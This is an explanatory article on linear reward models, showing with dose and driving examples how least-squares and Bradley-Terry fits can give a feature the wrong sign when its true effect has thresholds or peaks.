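# Linear Reward Models and Threshold Effects: How a Reward Model Can Learn the Wrong Direction of a Feature

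## What is a linear reward model, and what can it not express?

A linear reward model scores an outcome by multiplying each of several measured properties by a fixed number and adding the results. A computer system then searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Researchers estimate the fixed numbers from people's choices or behaviour, because for many tasks nobody can write a good scoring formula by hand. The method works poorly when people want more of something only up to a certain point, or care about it only beyond a certain point.

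Suppose a drug helps a patient up to a safe dose and harms the patient above it. A linear reward model multiplies the dose by a single weight, so each extra unit changes the score by the same amount. If the weight is positive, the largest available dose scores highest. If it is negative, giving no drug scores highest. If it is zero, every dose scores the same, so no weight makes the safe dose score higher than every other dose.

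Some terms are needed from here on. A *reward model* is a function that researchers fit to human judgements or behaviour, and that gives each outcome a score for a system to maximise. A *feature* is a measured property of an outcome, such as dose, speed or the length of an answer. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a feature, and its sign determines whether more of the feature counts as better or worse. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions or answers; training pushes the policy towards high reward. A linear reward model with n features is then

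r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the feature values of the outcome x and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for learning from an expert's demonstrations, with known features and unknown weights. Their running example was highway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. They could both drive, they wrote, but did not believe they could specify the reward for driving well.

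Each weight is the change in score from one more unit of its feature, with the other features held fixed. So in the drug example, going from 2 units to 4 must change the score by the same amount as going from 10 to 12.

### Fitting the weights to comparisons

Many systems get their weights from comparisons: a person sees two outcomes, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model links that choice to the rewards by assuming

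P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give even odds. If A's reward is one point higher, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call this model of choice a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on a reward learned from people's judgements. Fitting the reward model means searching for the weights that make the answers people gave most probable.

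Only the difference r(A) − r(B) enters the formula. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons can therefore identify only the parts of a reward that affect differences. Adding ten points to every outcome's reward leaves the predictions unchanged, and a comparison gives no information about a feature's weight if the feature has the same value in A and B. For the drug, the formula must also predict the same odds for choosing 4 units over 2 as for choosing 12 over 10. If people prefer 4 to 2 and 10 to 12, the first preference pushes the weight up and the second pushes it down, so its final sign depends on which doses the comparisons covered.

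The Bradley–Terry formula is a contested assumption about people. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that real preferences better fitted a formula based on how far each stretch of behaviour departs from the best available decisions, rather than on the sum of its rewards. A linear reward can go into either formula, so settling this dispute about what people compare would not solve the present problem.

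When the outcome is a whole course of behaviour, linear models usually sum each feature over time and then apply the weight, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. A patient who takes 5 units on each of two days has the same summed dose as a patient who takes 10 on one day and none on the next. Any weight on that sum therefore gives both the same reward for dose, even if 10 units at once is dangerous. Any such threshold has to be built into the feature before it is summed.

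### Four shapes that one weight cannot express

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print the "true" reward functions of three simulators, for insulin dosing, highway traffic and pandemic restrictions. Other researchers wrote them as test cases. The functions include real examples of the shapes that cause problems for a linear reward model.

The simplest is a *step*, where the reward jumps at some value and is flat on either side. One of the insulin rewards, which counts costs, subtracts a fixed amount (about 0.13) at every time step when the patient's blood glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. It subtracts the same amount for a reading of 69 as for a reading of 40, and nothing for a reading of 71.

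With a *levelling-off*, more of the feature increases the reward up to a point and has no effect after that. For example, a self-driving car in the highway simulator is penalized for following too closely. The penalty shrinks as the gap grows to one second of travel, and any extra distance adds no reward.

A *peak* is a best value with worse values on both sides. The second insulin reward scores glucose by medical risk, which its formula sets to zero at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. The reward peaks there, and is about 25 points lower at a reading of 70 and about 30 points lower at 300.

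Another shape is the *sudden drop*, where reward rises with the feature and then collapses at a particular value. The drug has this shape if the harm sets in all at once. The closest example in the simulators is the patient's death, for which both insulin rewards assign minus ten trillion, compared with a penalty of a few dozen points for a bad glucose reading.

An effect is *monotonic* if more of the feature never hurts, or if more of it never helps. Steps and plateaus are monotonic, but a peak or a drop after a rise is not. A drop after a flat stretch is just a downward step, so it is monotonic. A monotonic effect has a correct sign even when no single weight gets its size right. For example, a positive weight on the gap between cars has the right sign below one second, and above that it only gives too much reward for extra distance. If the effect has a peak, any nonzero weight has the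 wrong sign on one side of the peak.

Steps, plateaus and sudden drops are *threshold effects*, because something changes abruptly at a particular value. The glucose peak is smooth and has no threshold, but a single weight still cannot represent it. All four shapes are cases of *misspecification*, meaning that no choice of weights lets the model represent the true reward.

### Linear in what?

So far the one weight has multiplied the raw measurement. But "linear" commits a model only to adding up weighted features, and a feature can be any function of the measurement that somebody has thought to compute. Suppose the safe dose is 8 units. Give the model a feature that equals 1 when the dose is above 8 and 0 otherwise, and it can express a step at 8 with an ordinary weight. Give it also the number of units by which the dose exceeds 8, and it can express the whole story of the drug:

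r = w₁·(dose) + w₂·(1 if dose is above 8) + w₃·(units above 8)

If w₁ is positive, w₂ is negative, and w₃ is negative enough to outweigh w₁, the score rises up to 8, drops, and then keeps falling. This is still a linear reward model, and the Bradley–Terry fitting procedure is the same. The original failure therefore came as much from the available features as from adding them up.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) note in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that any reward over finitely many outcomes is linear if each outcome has its own feature. But using more features requires more data. Their method learns an opponent's reward from repeated play, and their bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of features and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions. In a game where each side has 10 actions, replacing 5 well-chosen features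 with one for each of the 100 outcomes makes the bound 20 times larger, and getting back to the old bound takes about 400 times as many interactions.

Linear reward models differ a lot in what they can express, depending on their features. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a linear reward fitted by Bradley–Terry comparisons between patients who stayed stable and patients who went into septic shock. The reward has one weight for every combination of a patient's state and a cluster label, so it is almost like a lookup table and can take any shape across those combinations. Abbeel and Ng did something similar in a grid world, using 64 yes/no features, one for each block of the map. A robot's reward with a single weight on "distance to the person" can express far less.

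Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) make the opposite complaint in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Their robot played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Speed and angle are enough to describe a shot, but a linear model would need further features, such as the distance to each target, to represent how the targets compare. They call linearity "very limiting" for this reason and fitted a Gaussian process, a more flexible model, instead.

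A linear reward's accuracy can depend heavily on its features, as a test by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows. They fitted linear rewards both on features that a language model had designed for the task and on the simulator's raw observations, then measured how closely each reward's ranking of courses of behaviour matched the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. On two pandemic rewards, the designed features scored 0.73 and 0.94, and the raw observations scored −0.42 and −0.05. On two insulin rewards, the designed features scored 0.74 and 0.71, and the raw observations scored 0.44 and 0.07. The paper attributes the gap to the many redundant numbers in the raw observations, on which the procedure wasted its questions, rather than to thresholds and peaks.

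Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by some error in each state, the policy their algorithm finds is worse than the expert's by at most a constant multiple of the largest error. This guarantee is useful when the reward curves only gently. But if the reward drops suddenly as a continuous measurement changes, any straight line must miss it by at least half the height of the drop near that point. The guarantee is therefore weak for sudden drops, where a patient would most want it.

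### Why researchers still choose linear rewards

Researchers who use linear rewards know about these limits and use them anyway. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call linear rewards standard both in reinforcement learning and in inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from observed behaviour. Bergerault and colleagues call them a popular modelling assumption. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use one for a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with features such as the distance to each and how upright the cup is.

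The simplest reason to use a linear model is that it has few numbers to estimate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the reward really is a weighted sum of the measured properties, a fairly small number of comparisons is in principle enough to determine the reward for every course of behaviour. It adds that in practice one generally does not know whether the reward has that form, so data sets should be considerably larger than the minimum.

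Weights are also easy to read. Bergerault and colleagues give this as an advantage, as do Shi and Knox (2026) in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. A neural network is harder to read, but weights can mislead when the true reward isn't linear. Somebody who finds a negative weight on dose will conclude that the drug is harmful, because the weight doesn't show that the true effect changes direction.

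Much of the recent robotics work seems to use linear models mainly because they make it easy to choose informative questions. People can answer only a limited number of questions, so a system should ask the ones that teach it most. Think of every possible set of weights as a point in space. If people answer without error, learning that someone prefers A to B rules out all the points on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The best question splits the remaining region in half, and ten such questions leave about a thousandth of it. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose questions by how much of the region each would remove. In simulated driving, their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided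 Preference Learning*, build on the same geometric approach, with a teacher who already knows the target and can rule out more than half of the remaining region at a time.

Shi and Knox say that their method depends on this geometry, which makes sense only for linear rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assume linearity so that they can choose questions actively, though they test against true rewards that are not linear. The same calculation does not carry over easily to a flexible model. Bıyık and colleagues explain that it would take many draws from the model for each course of behaviour, whereas a linear model needs only one draw of the weights. They worked out a more practical formula for their own model, based on its average prediction and its uncertainty.

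These are mostly reasons of convenience, and hardly anyone argues that human preferences are weighted sums of raw measurements. Shi and Knox come closest, citing an argument from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that linear rewards are necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient. But the argument relies on the features to capture any nonlinearity, so it holds only if whoever designs the features already knows where the thresholds are.

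### Dawes's defence

An older and better argument for weighted sums is that they predict well. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared simple formulas with expert judgement. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings. A weighted sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings when the weights were fitted, and 0.48 when all three counted equally.

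Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had also tried random weights, drawing them ten thousand times for each of five studies and fixing only the signs in advance. On average, the random formulas did better than the human judges in four of the studies and tied with them in the fifth. In the fifth study, the experimenters had computed the true value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products. Although this is not a weighted sum of the features, a sum with equal weights still correlated 0.97 with it.

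Dawes's explanation was that people are good at picking the relevant variables but bad at combining them. Weighted sums combine variables well if each one is "conditionally monotone", meaning that it can be scaled so that higher values predict a better result whatever the other variables are. Test scores and grades plausibly meet this condition, but a drug dose with a safe limit does not unless someone first recodes it, for instance as distance from the best dose.

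In those experiments, people who already knew each variable's direction supplied the signs. A reward model usually has to learn them from data. Shi and Knox's method can avoid this by requiring designers to orient every feature so that larger values are better, which is also Dawes's condition. If negative weights are needed, the method widens the search to allow them. An example from Dawes shows how a wrong sign can do more damage than wrong sizes. For two uncorrelated features X and Y of equal spread, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so getting the sizes badly wrong does modest damage. If the sizes are right but one sign is flipped, as in X + 2Y and X − 2Y, the correlation is −0.60.

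## When does a single feature get the wrong sign?

If a reward model has only one feature and that feature's effect is monotonic, the model will learn the correct sign from data. If the effect has a peak or a sudden drop, the sign depends on which outcomes the researchers collected judgements about. For example, a model can learn that a drug is good or bad depending on which doses were judged. Even with the same doses, training on scores can give the opposite sign from training on comparisons.

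In the earlier drug example, the safe limit is 8 units. The reward equals the dose x up to that limit and −20 above it, so giving no drug earns 0 and giving 8.1 units earns −20. Dose is the reward model's only feature.

### Fitting a line to scores

Suppose people give each dose a numerical score, and the scores equal the true reward. The usual way to fit a line to the scores is least squares, which picks the weight (the line's slope) and the constant that minimise the average squared error. The weight is then the covariance of dose and score divided by the variance of dose. It equals the slope of the true curve if that curve is straight, and otherwise it is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring data points, as Shlomo Yitzhaki showed in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics* (1996).

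The derivation is short. Call the true reward curve g and the mean of the data μ. The reward at x is the reward at the bottom of the range plus all the rises and falls on the way up to x. So a small stretch of the curve at t, with slope g′(t), contributes to the reward of every outcome above t and of none below it. Putting this into the covariance gives

Cov(x, g(x)) = ∫ g′(t) · E[(x − μ) · 1(x > t)] dt

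where 1(x > t) equals 1 for outcomes above t and 0 for the rest. Dividing by the variance gives

fitted slope = ∫ g′(t) w(t) dt, with w(t) = E[(x − μ) · 1(x > t)] / Var(x)

The weights w(t) add up to 1. Heckman and Pinto (2022) check this in *Revised Yitzhaki* by applying the formula to a straight line. The line's slope is the same everywhere, so the weighted average must equal that slope.

The weights are also never negative. When t is at the bottom of the range, every outcome is above it, and their deviations from the mean sum to zero. Raising t toward the mean removes negative deviations, so the sum rises. Raising it past the mean removes positive deviations, so the sum falls, reaching zero at the top of the range. The weights are therefore largest at the mean and vanish at the edges of the data, as Kunievsky (2025) notes in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*.

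These weights apply to intervals of the feature's values, and an interval can get a large weight even if few people fall in it. Yitzhaki was concerned about this in regressions of spending on income, where the fitted slope depends heavily on how the rich behave because high incomes are spread over a very long range.

If a feature is monotonic, so that more of it never lowers the reward, none of the slopes is negative, and no average of them with non-negative weights can be negative either. A linear model therefore gets the right sign for both the step in the insulin cost and the levelling-off in the car-following penalty, provided the data include part of the range where the reward changes. Magdon-Ismail and Sill (2008), in *A Linear Fit Gets the Correct Monotonicity Directions*, proved that the same holds for several monotonic features at once if they are independent of each other or jointly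 Gaussian. They also gave an example in which correlated features get the wrong direction, so the guarantee for a single feature does not always hold when features are correlated.

If the effect has a peak, the average combines positive and negative slopes, and the result depends on how much weight each gets. For a quadratic curve, the simplest case, *Estimating the Average Slope* (2003) shows that the straight-line fit gives the plain average slope. If the data are spread evenly over an interval, that average is positive when the middle of the interval is below the peak and negative when it is above. So two teams could study the same peak, one with mostly low values and one with mostly high values, and report opposite signs even if both fit their data correctly.

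### The dose example with scores

For doses spread evenly from 0 to some top dose b, the weights work out as

w(t) = 6t(b − t) / b³

If the top dose is 8, the true slope is 1 everywhere in the data, so the fitted weight is +1.

Now let the doses run from 0 to 10. The weights become 0.006 · t(10 − t), which is 0.15 at the mean dose of 5 and 0.096 at the limit of 8. The rising stretch has slope 1 and contributes the total weight between 0 and 8:

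∫ from 0 to 8 of 0.006 · t(10 − t) dt = 0.896

A sudden drop is the limiting case of a very steep stretch, and it contributes its height times the weight at that point. Here the reward falls from 8 to −20, a drop of 28:

−28 × 0.096 = −2.688

The curve is flat above 8 units, so that part adds nothing to the fitted weight, which is 0.896 − 2.688 = −1.79. According to this line, each extra unit of the drug lowers the reward by 1.79 points and the best dose is zero. The reward actually rises up to 8 units, four fifths of the range, so the weight has the wrong sign there.

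The weight turns negative when the top dose reaches about 8.44, even though only one dose in nineteen is then above the limit. The size of the drop also matters. With doses from 0 to 10, the weight is negative only if the drop exceeds 0.896 / 0.096, or about 9.3 points. If an overdose were worth −1 instead of −20, the weight would still be positive, and at −2 it would be negative.

### Fitting a weight to comparisons

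Comparisons need a different rule. Let d = xA − xB be the difference in the feature between outcomes A and B, let p be the true chance that people prefer A, and let σ be the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). With one feature, the model's predicted chance of preferring A is σ(wd). Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the weight w that maximises

L(w) = E[p · log σ(wd) + (1 − p) · log σ(−wd)]

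where E is the average over the pairs in the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the same formula, with each person's actual answer in place of p, as the standard way to learn a reward. Its first and second derivatives are

L′(w) = E[(p − σ(wd)) · d]

L″(w) = −E[σ(wd) · (1 − σ(wd)) · d²]

The second derivative is negative whenever the pairs differ in the feature at all, so L is concave: it has no more than one peak and no false summits. To find which side of zero the peak is on, one only needs the slope at w = 0, where σ equals one half:

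L′(0) = E[(p − ½)(xA − xB)]

The fitted weight has the same sign as this number, because the likelihood is still rising at zero if the number is positive and falling if it is negative. Each comparison pulls the weight towards the preferred side in proportion to how far apart the two outcomes are, except that a pair on which people split evenly has no pull.

A single monotonic feature also can't get the wrong sign here. If people choose the outcome with more of the feature at least half the time in every pair, every term in the average is zero or positive, so the average can't be negative. Otherwise, the sign depends on which pairs are compared and how often.

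No weight can rank the safe dose first, so the fit can only approximate the preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that a single weight can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three options on a line.

### The dose example with comparisons

Draw both doses of each pair at random between 0 and 10, and suppose that people always choose the dose with the higher true reward. There are three cases:

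- Both doses are at or below 8 in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. People choose the higher dose, and the two doses are 8/3 units apart on average.
- One dose is below the limit and the other above it in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. People choose the lower dose. The doses average 4 and 9, so they are 5 units apart on average.
- Both doses are above 8 in the remaining 4% of pairs. Both are worth −20, so people split evenly and the pair has no pull.

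When people are certain, p − ½ is either +½ or −½, so it is easier to work with twice the average:

0.64 × 8/3 − 0.32 × 5 = 1.707 − 1.600 = +0.107

The weight learned from comparisons is positive, whereas scores for the same range of doses gave −1.79. The signs differ because the fit to scores has to account for a drop of 28 points at the overdose, while comparisons record only that the overdose is worse than the other dose in the pair. The comparisons would be the same if the overdose were worth −1 or minus a million.

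The positive weight is only about 0.013, so the fitted model gives 10 units a 53% chance of being preferred to none, whereas people would choose none every time. But a system that maximizes the score will choose the largest dose, however small the positive weight is.

The table shows how the results of both methods change as the top dose increases. The last column is twice the average in the sign rule, so it gives the sign of the fitted weight but not its size.

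| Top dose | Share of doses above the limit | Weight fitted to scores | Sign rule for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | +1.00 | +2.67 |
| 9 | 11% | −0.88 | +1.22 |
| 10 | 20% | −1.79 | +0.11 |
| 11 | 27% | −2.21 | −0.77 |
| 12 | 33% | −2.37 | −1.48 |

The weight learned from comparisons changes sign at a top dose of about 10.11. If the top dose is between 8.44 and 10.11, two teams with the same doses and perfectly honest raters would disagree about whether the drug is good, because one asked for scores and the other for comparisons.

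### How noise and missed harms move the sign

Real people are less consistent than this. Suppose they answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the true rewards. They still reject an overdose practically every time, since it is at least 20 points worse. But a choice between 4 units and 4.5 is now fairly close, with the higher dose winning 62% of the time. This weakens the pull of the pairs below the limit, as if their average distance had shrunk from 2.67 units to 2.37. The sum becomes

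0.64 × 2.37 − 0.32 × 5 = −0.08

and the weight turns negative. The doses and the true reward are the same as before, and only the consistency of the answers has changed.

Noise helps here because it makes the frequency of a choice depend on the size of the difference. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these frequencies recover little information about size. People choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one nearly 100% of the time, and they choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice just about as often, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. In the dose example, people reject an overdose worth −20 about as reliably as one worth −2,000.

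People may also fail to notice the harm. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In both cases the answers are split nearly 50–50, so the standard fit assigns the options nearly equal rewards. A rater could easily miss an overdose, for instance when reading only a summary of the treatment. In the noisy version of the example, once people choose the overdose in 3 of every 100 pairs that straddle the limit, the average rises just above zero and the weight is positive again.

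Asking people how much better one option is would recover the strength of their preference, which a plain choice leaves out. Whitfill and Slocum did this with more than 25,000 judgements, in which raters said how much they would pay to replace one answer from a language model with a better one. Raters reported that this took about 6 to 10% longer per comparison. On judgements held back from training, a model trained on the amounts had a squared error 56% smaller than one trained on plain choices, but the test measured how well each model predicted the amounts, which only the first was trained to do.

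Whitfill and Slocum fit the reward by least squares on the differences. For pairs of doses drawn independently from 0 to 10, this gives a weight of −1.79, exactly the same as fitting scores. Using the size of the harm makes the weight negative, but it doesn't help the model represent a safe dose. The model would recommend no drug, which is better than an overdose but 8 points worse than the right dose.

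### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more data may not correct a wrong sign if the feature's true effect is nonlinear. With a linear effect, the fitted weight approaches the true one as data accumulates, whichever doses the data covers. *Models as Approximations* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2015) proves that the best linear fit depends on how the feature is distributed in the data if and only if the true curve is nonlinear. The paper extends the basic idea to maximum likelihood, which is how researchers fit Bradley–Terry models.

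A larger sample therefore brings the weight closer to the best fit for the doses sampled. With a million scores, the weight is very close to −1.79 if the doses range from 0 to 10 and to +1 if they range from 0 to 8. Buja and colleagues warn that two studies with the same features and model can seem to contradict each other just because their data cover different ranges.

They also describe how a nonlinear truth makes estimates vary from sample to sample even if the answers contain no noise. This effect is large in the dose example, where the comparisons are error-free. The average pull is 0.107, while the individual pulls have a standard deviation of about 4.1. With 100 random pairs, the fitted weight is negative about 40% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes roughly 6,000 pairs. More pairs make the weight more likely to have the sign that the mix of pairs favours, which is positive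 here, but a positive weight still gets every pair that straddles the limit wrong.

The data may not look suspicious either. Buja and colleagues note that a linear model fits well over a narrow range because most curves are nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For doses from 0 to 8, the line fits the scores perfectly, and there is no sign in those scores of what happens at 8.1.

Xing shows that a reward model can still get the wrong answer with unlimited data and a more flexible form. In the example, each of three items, A, B and C, gets its own score, so the scores don't have to lie on a line. A is better than B, which is better than C. People usually choose the better item in every pair, but they compare B with C much more carefully than A with C. They therefore choose B over C so consistently that the fit raises B's score above A's. Here, too, the result depends on which pairs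 people compare and how often, but the cause is uneven attention rather than a threshold.

### Choosing the questions

If the mix of questions determines a feature's learned sign, a method that chooses its own questions can change that sign. As the previous section described, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, among others, choose the comparisons they expect to be most informative. These methods use the reward model itself to estimate how informative a comparison will be, so they rely on the linear assumption both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

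When a straight line is fitted to scores, the most informative doses are the two ends of the range, because the slope is most certain when the points are far apart. With doses from 0 to 10, the method queries 0 and 10 but never 8, receives scores of 0 and −20, and fits a weight of −2. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that the best next query for a linear regression does not depend on earlier answers, so the method keeps querying the ends however badly the line fits.

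Comparisons work in a similar way. When the weight is close to zero, the information in a pair grows with the square of the distance between the doses, so comparing 0 with 10 gives 25 times as much information as comparing two doses 2 units apart. People prefer 0 to 10, so the weight becomes negative, whereas error-free answers about random pairs made it positive. Once the weight's magnitude exceeds about 0.24, closer pairs become more informative. But if their answers move the weight back towards zero, the widest pair becomes the most informative again and its answer makes the weight more negative.

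If people compared only doses 2 units apart, spread evenly over the same range, the result would be the opposite, because three quarters of the pairs would lie entirely within the safe range, where people prefer the higher dose.

Sloman and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each. Choosing the questions led to worse predictions than asking them at random. When the fitted model had the right form, choosing the questions reduced the error faster, and both approaches ended up equally accurate.

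The same happened in a simulated preference experiment in which people accepted or refused gambles. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, while the fitted model assumed the simpler expected utility theory. These experiments measured prediction errors, not signs. The arithmetic above shows that active questioning can reverse a sign, but the simulations don't show how often it does so in deployed systems.

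Assuming the answers were noisier than they really were reduced the problem in both settings, but the model then learned less from each answer. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) proposes also favouring questions that resemble the cases the model will later have to judge. In the paper's experiments, this led to better predictions than choosing questions for information alone. The analysis separates error due to the model's form, which no choice of training data can reduce, from error due to how the model was trained. Representative questions help with the second kind. In the drug example, the model would still be limited to a straight line, but it would be the best line for the doses doctors actually consider.

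Another option is to stop distant pairs from counting more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies what happens when one linear model has to combine the linear rewards of several people or written principles. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this setting and shown that Bradley–Terry fits can fail basic requirements in it, for example by ranking B above A when everyone prefers A. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared options cover all directions evenly and have the same length. Dividing each difference by its size makes the lengths equal.

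Their proof assumes that each person's reward is linear, so it does not cover the drug. Using equal lengths there anyway makes the sum for doses from 0 to 10 equal to 0.64 − 0.32 = +0.32, which is just a count of which answer is more common. The weight then stays positive until the top dose reaches 12 units instead of 10.11.

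## How can a threshold in one feature reverse the sign of another?

A linear reward model with two related features can give one of them the wrong sign, even if more of either feature never hurts. This can happen when people stop caring about further increases in one feature above a threshold, but the model keeps adding to the score. The model then scores outcomes with a lot of that feature too highly. If those outcomes also have a lot of the second feature, the fit can offset the excess by giving the second feature a negative weight.

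### An example with three drivers

Suppose a self-driving car learns from judgements about human drivers. Let x₁ be the gap to the car in front, in seconds, and let x₂ be a score for smooth braking, where 0 is ordinary and 1 is clearly smoother. People want a gap of at least one second but don't value any extra distance, and they always like smoother braking:

r = (1 if x₁ is at least 1) + 0.5·x₂

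The data contain three drivers:

| Driver | Gap (x₁) | Smoothness (x₂) | True reward | 1·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary driver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful driver | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Weights of 1 on gap and −0.5 on smooth braking match every reward exactly, and no other weights do. The tailgater and the ordinary driver differ only in their gap, so one second of gap must be worth one point. A linear model must then add another point for the careful driver's extra second. But the careful driver's reward is only half a point higher than the ordinary driver's, so the model has to subtract half a point for smoother braking.

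Fitting the model to comparisons gives the same weights if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the true rewards. They then prefer the ordinary driver to the tailgater 73% of the time, the careful driver to the tailgater 82% of the time, and the careful driver to the ordinary one 62% of the time. The fitted model predicts exactly these percentages, so new judgements about the same three drivers would not reveal the error. The error appears only with a new kind of driver, such as one who keeps a two-second gap but brakes in the ordinary way. That driver's true reward is 1, but the model gives a score of 2, which is higher than its score for the careful driver.

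If people always chose the better driver, any weights with w₁ and w₁ + w₂ both positive would fit their answers, so w₂ could be positive or negative. Training from zero weights would make w₂ positive, because the better driver in each pair brakes at least as smoothly as the other. The wrong sign therefore comes from the choice frequencies, which indicate that the careful driver is only slightly better than the ordinary one.

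### Where the negative weight comes from

Kunievsky gives a general formula for the weight that least squares assigns to one feature when the model also includes others. Call the feature of interest T and the others X. Two quantities describe how T is related to X:

- Δ is the average value of T at given values of X, minus the best straight-line prediction of T from X. It is zero everywhere if the relationship is straight.
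- v is the variance that T still has when X is held fixed, averaged over the data.

Kunievsky's Proposition 1 can then be written as

weight on T = (v·S + Cov(r, Δ)) / (v + Var(Δ))

where S is an average of T's true slopes with the other features held fixed. Like Yitzhaki's average for a single feature, it never gives a slope a negative weight, so S has the right sign if T's effect is monotonic. The covariance term is a bias, and it can have either sign.

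For the three drivers, T is smoothness and X is the gap. Smoothness is 0, 0 and 1 at gaps of 0, 1 and 2 seconds. The best straight line through these values predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, which leaves Δ equal to 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6. The variance of Δ is

(1/36 + 4/36 + 1/36) / 3 = 1/18

and its covariance with the reward is

(0 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/3 + 1.5 × 1/6) / 3 = −1/36

Drivers with the same gap all brake equally smoothly, so v is zero and the true effect S drops out of the formula. The weight is (−1/36) / (1/18) = −0.5, which is entirely bias.

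The bias is negative because the two curves bend in opposite directions. The reward for the gap rises and then levels off (0, 1, 1), while smoothness starts flat and then rises. Fitting a straight line to the reward for the gap leaves errors of −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6, which are the opposite of Δ. A weight of −1 on smoothness therefore makes the fit exact, and adding it to the true effect of +0.5 gives −0.5. If smoothness had also gone 0, 1, 1, its weight would have been +1.5 and the gap's weight would have been zero.

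In Kunievsky's own example, parents' average income rises more and more steeply with years of schooling, so a straight line underestimates the income of the most educated parents. Their children also tend to stay in school longer, so a regression of children's schooling on parents' income, with parents' schooling as a linear control, will probably overstate the effect of income.

The bias can be large. Kunievsky simulated a feature that had no effect on the outcome but followed a sine curve in a second feature, which did. Least squares gave the irrelevant feature a weight of −0.51. In another simulation, the true effect was 1 and the fitted weight was 2.0. Each simulated data set had a million observations, so sampling error explains very little of either error.

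A feature's own threshold can reverse its sign in the same way. Suppose three drivers keep gaps of 0, 1 and 3 seconds and have 0, 1 and 2 years of experience. The reward is 1 if the gap is at least one second and 0 otherwise, regardless of experience. Only one linear function fits all three drivers exactly, and it gives the gap a weight of −1 and experience a weight of +2. If the gap were the only feature, its weight would be positive.

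### How much independent variation is enough?

The formula also shows how much braking smoothness must vary among drivers with the same gap to restore the right sign. Suppose each driver's smoothness is now the earlier value for their gap plus a random deviation with mean zero and variance v, unrelated to the gap. The three gaps are still equally common.

The true slope for smoothness is 0.5 everywhere, so S is 0.5. The deviations don't change Δ or its covariance with the reward. The weight on smoothness is therefore

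(0.5v − 1/36) / (v + 1/18) = 0.5 − 1 / (1 + 18v)

This is positive when v is greater than 1/18, a standard deviation of about 0.24. The table also gives the result when smoothness is the model's only feature.

| Variance of smoothness at a given gap | Weight on smoothness, gap included | Weight on smoothness, gap left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| 1/36 | −0.17 | +0.94 |
| 1/18 | 0 | +0.90 |
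| 1/9 | +0.17 | +0.83 |
| 1/2 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.59 |

These numbers are for least squares. A Bradley–Terry fit weights the pairs differently, so its weight would generally cross zero at another variance.

Adding one well-chosen outcome can help as much as adding general variety. Fitting least squares to the original three drivers plus the one with a two-second gap and ordinary braking gives smoothness a weight of +0.33.

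Kunievsky suggests correcting the model by adding a feature, the average value of T at each value of X. In the example, this would be the average smoothness of drivers with the same gap. The weight on smoothness would then be 0.5 for any v above zero, since only differences between drivers with the same gap would affect it. Kunievsky admits that anyone who can estimate this average flexibly could also fit a flexible model to the outcome itself.

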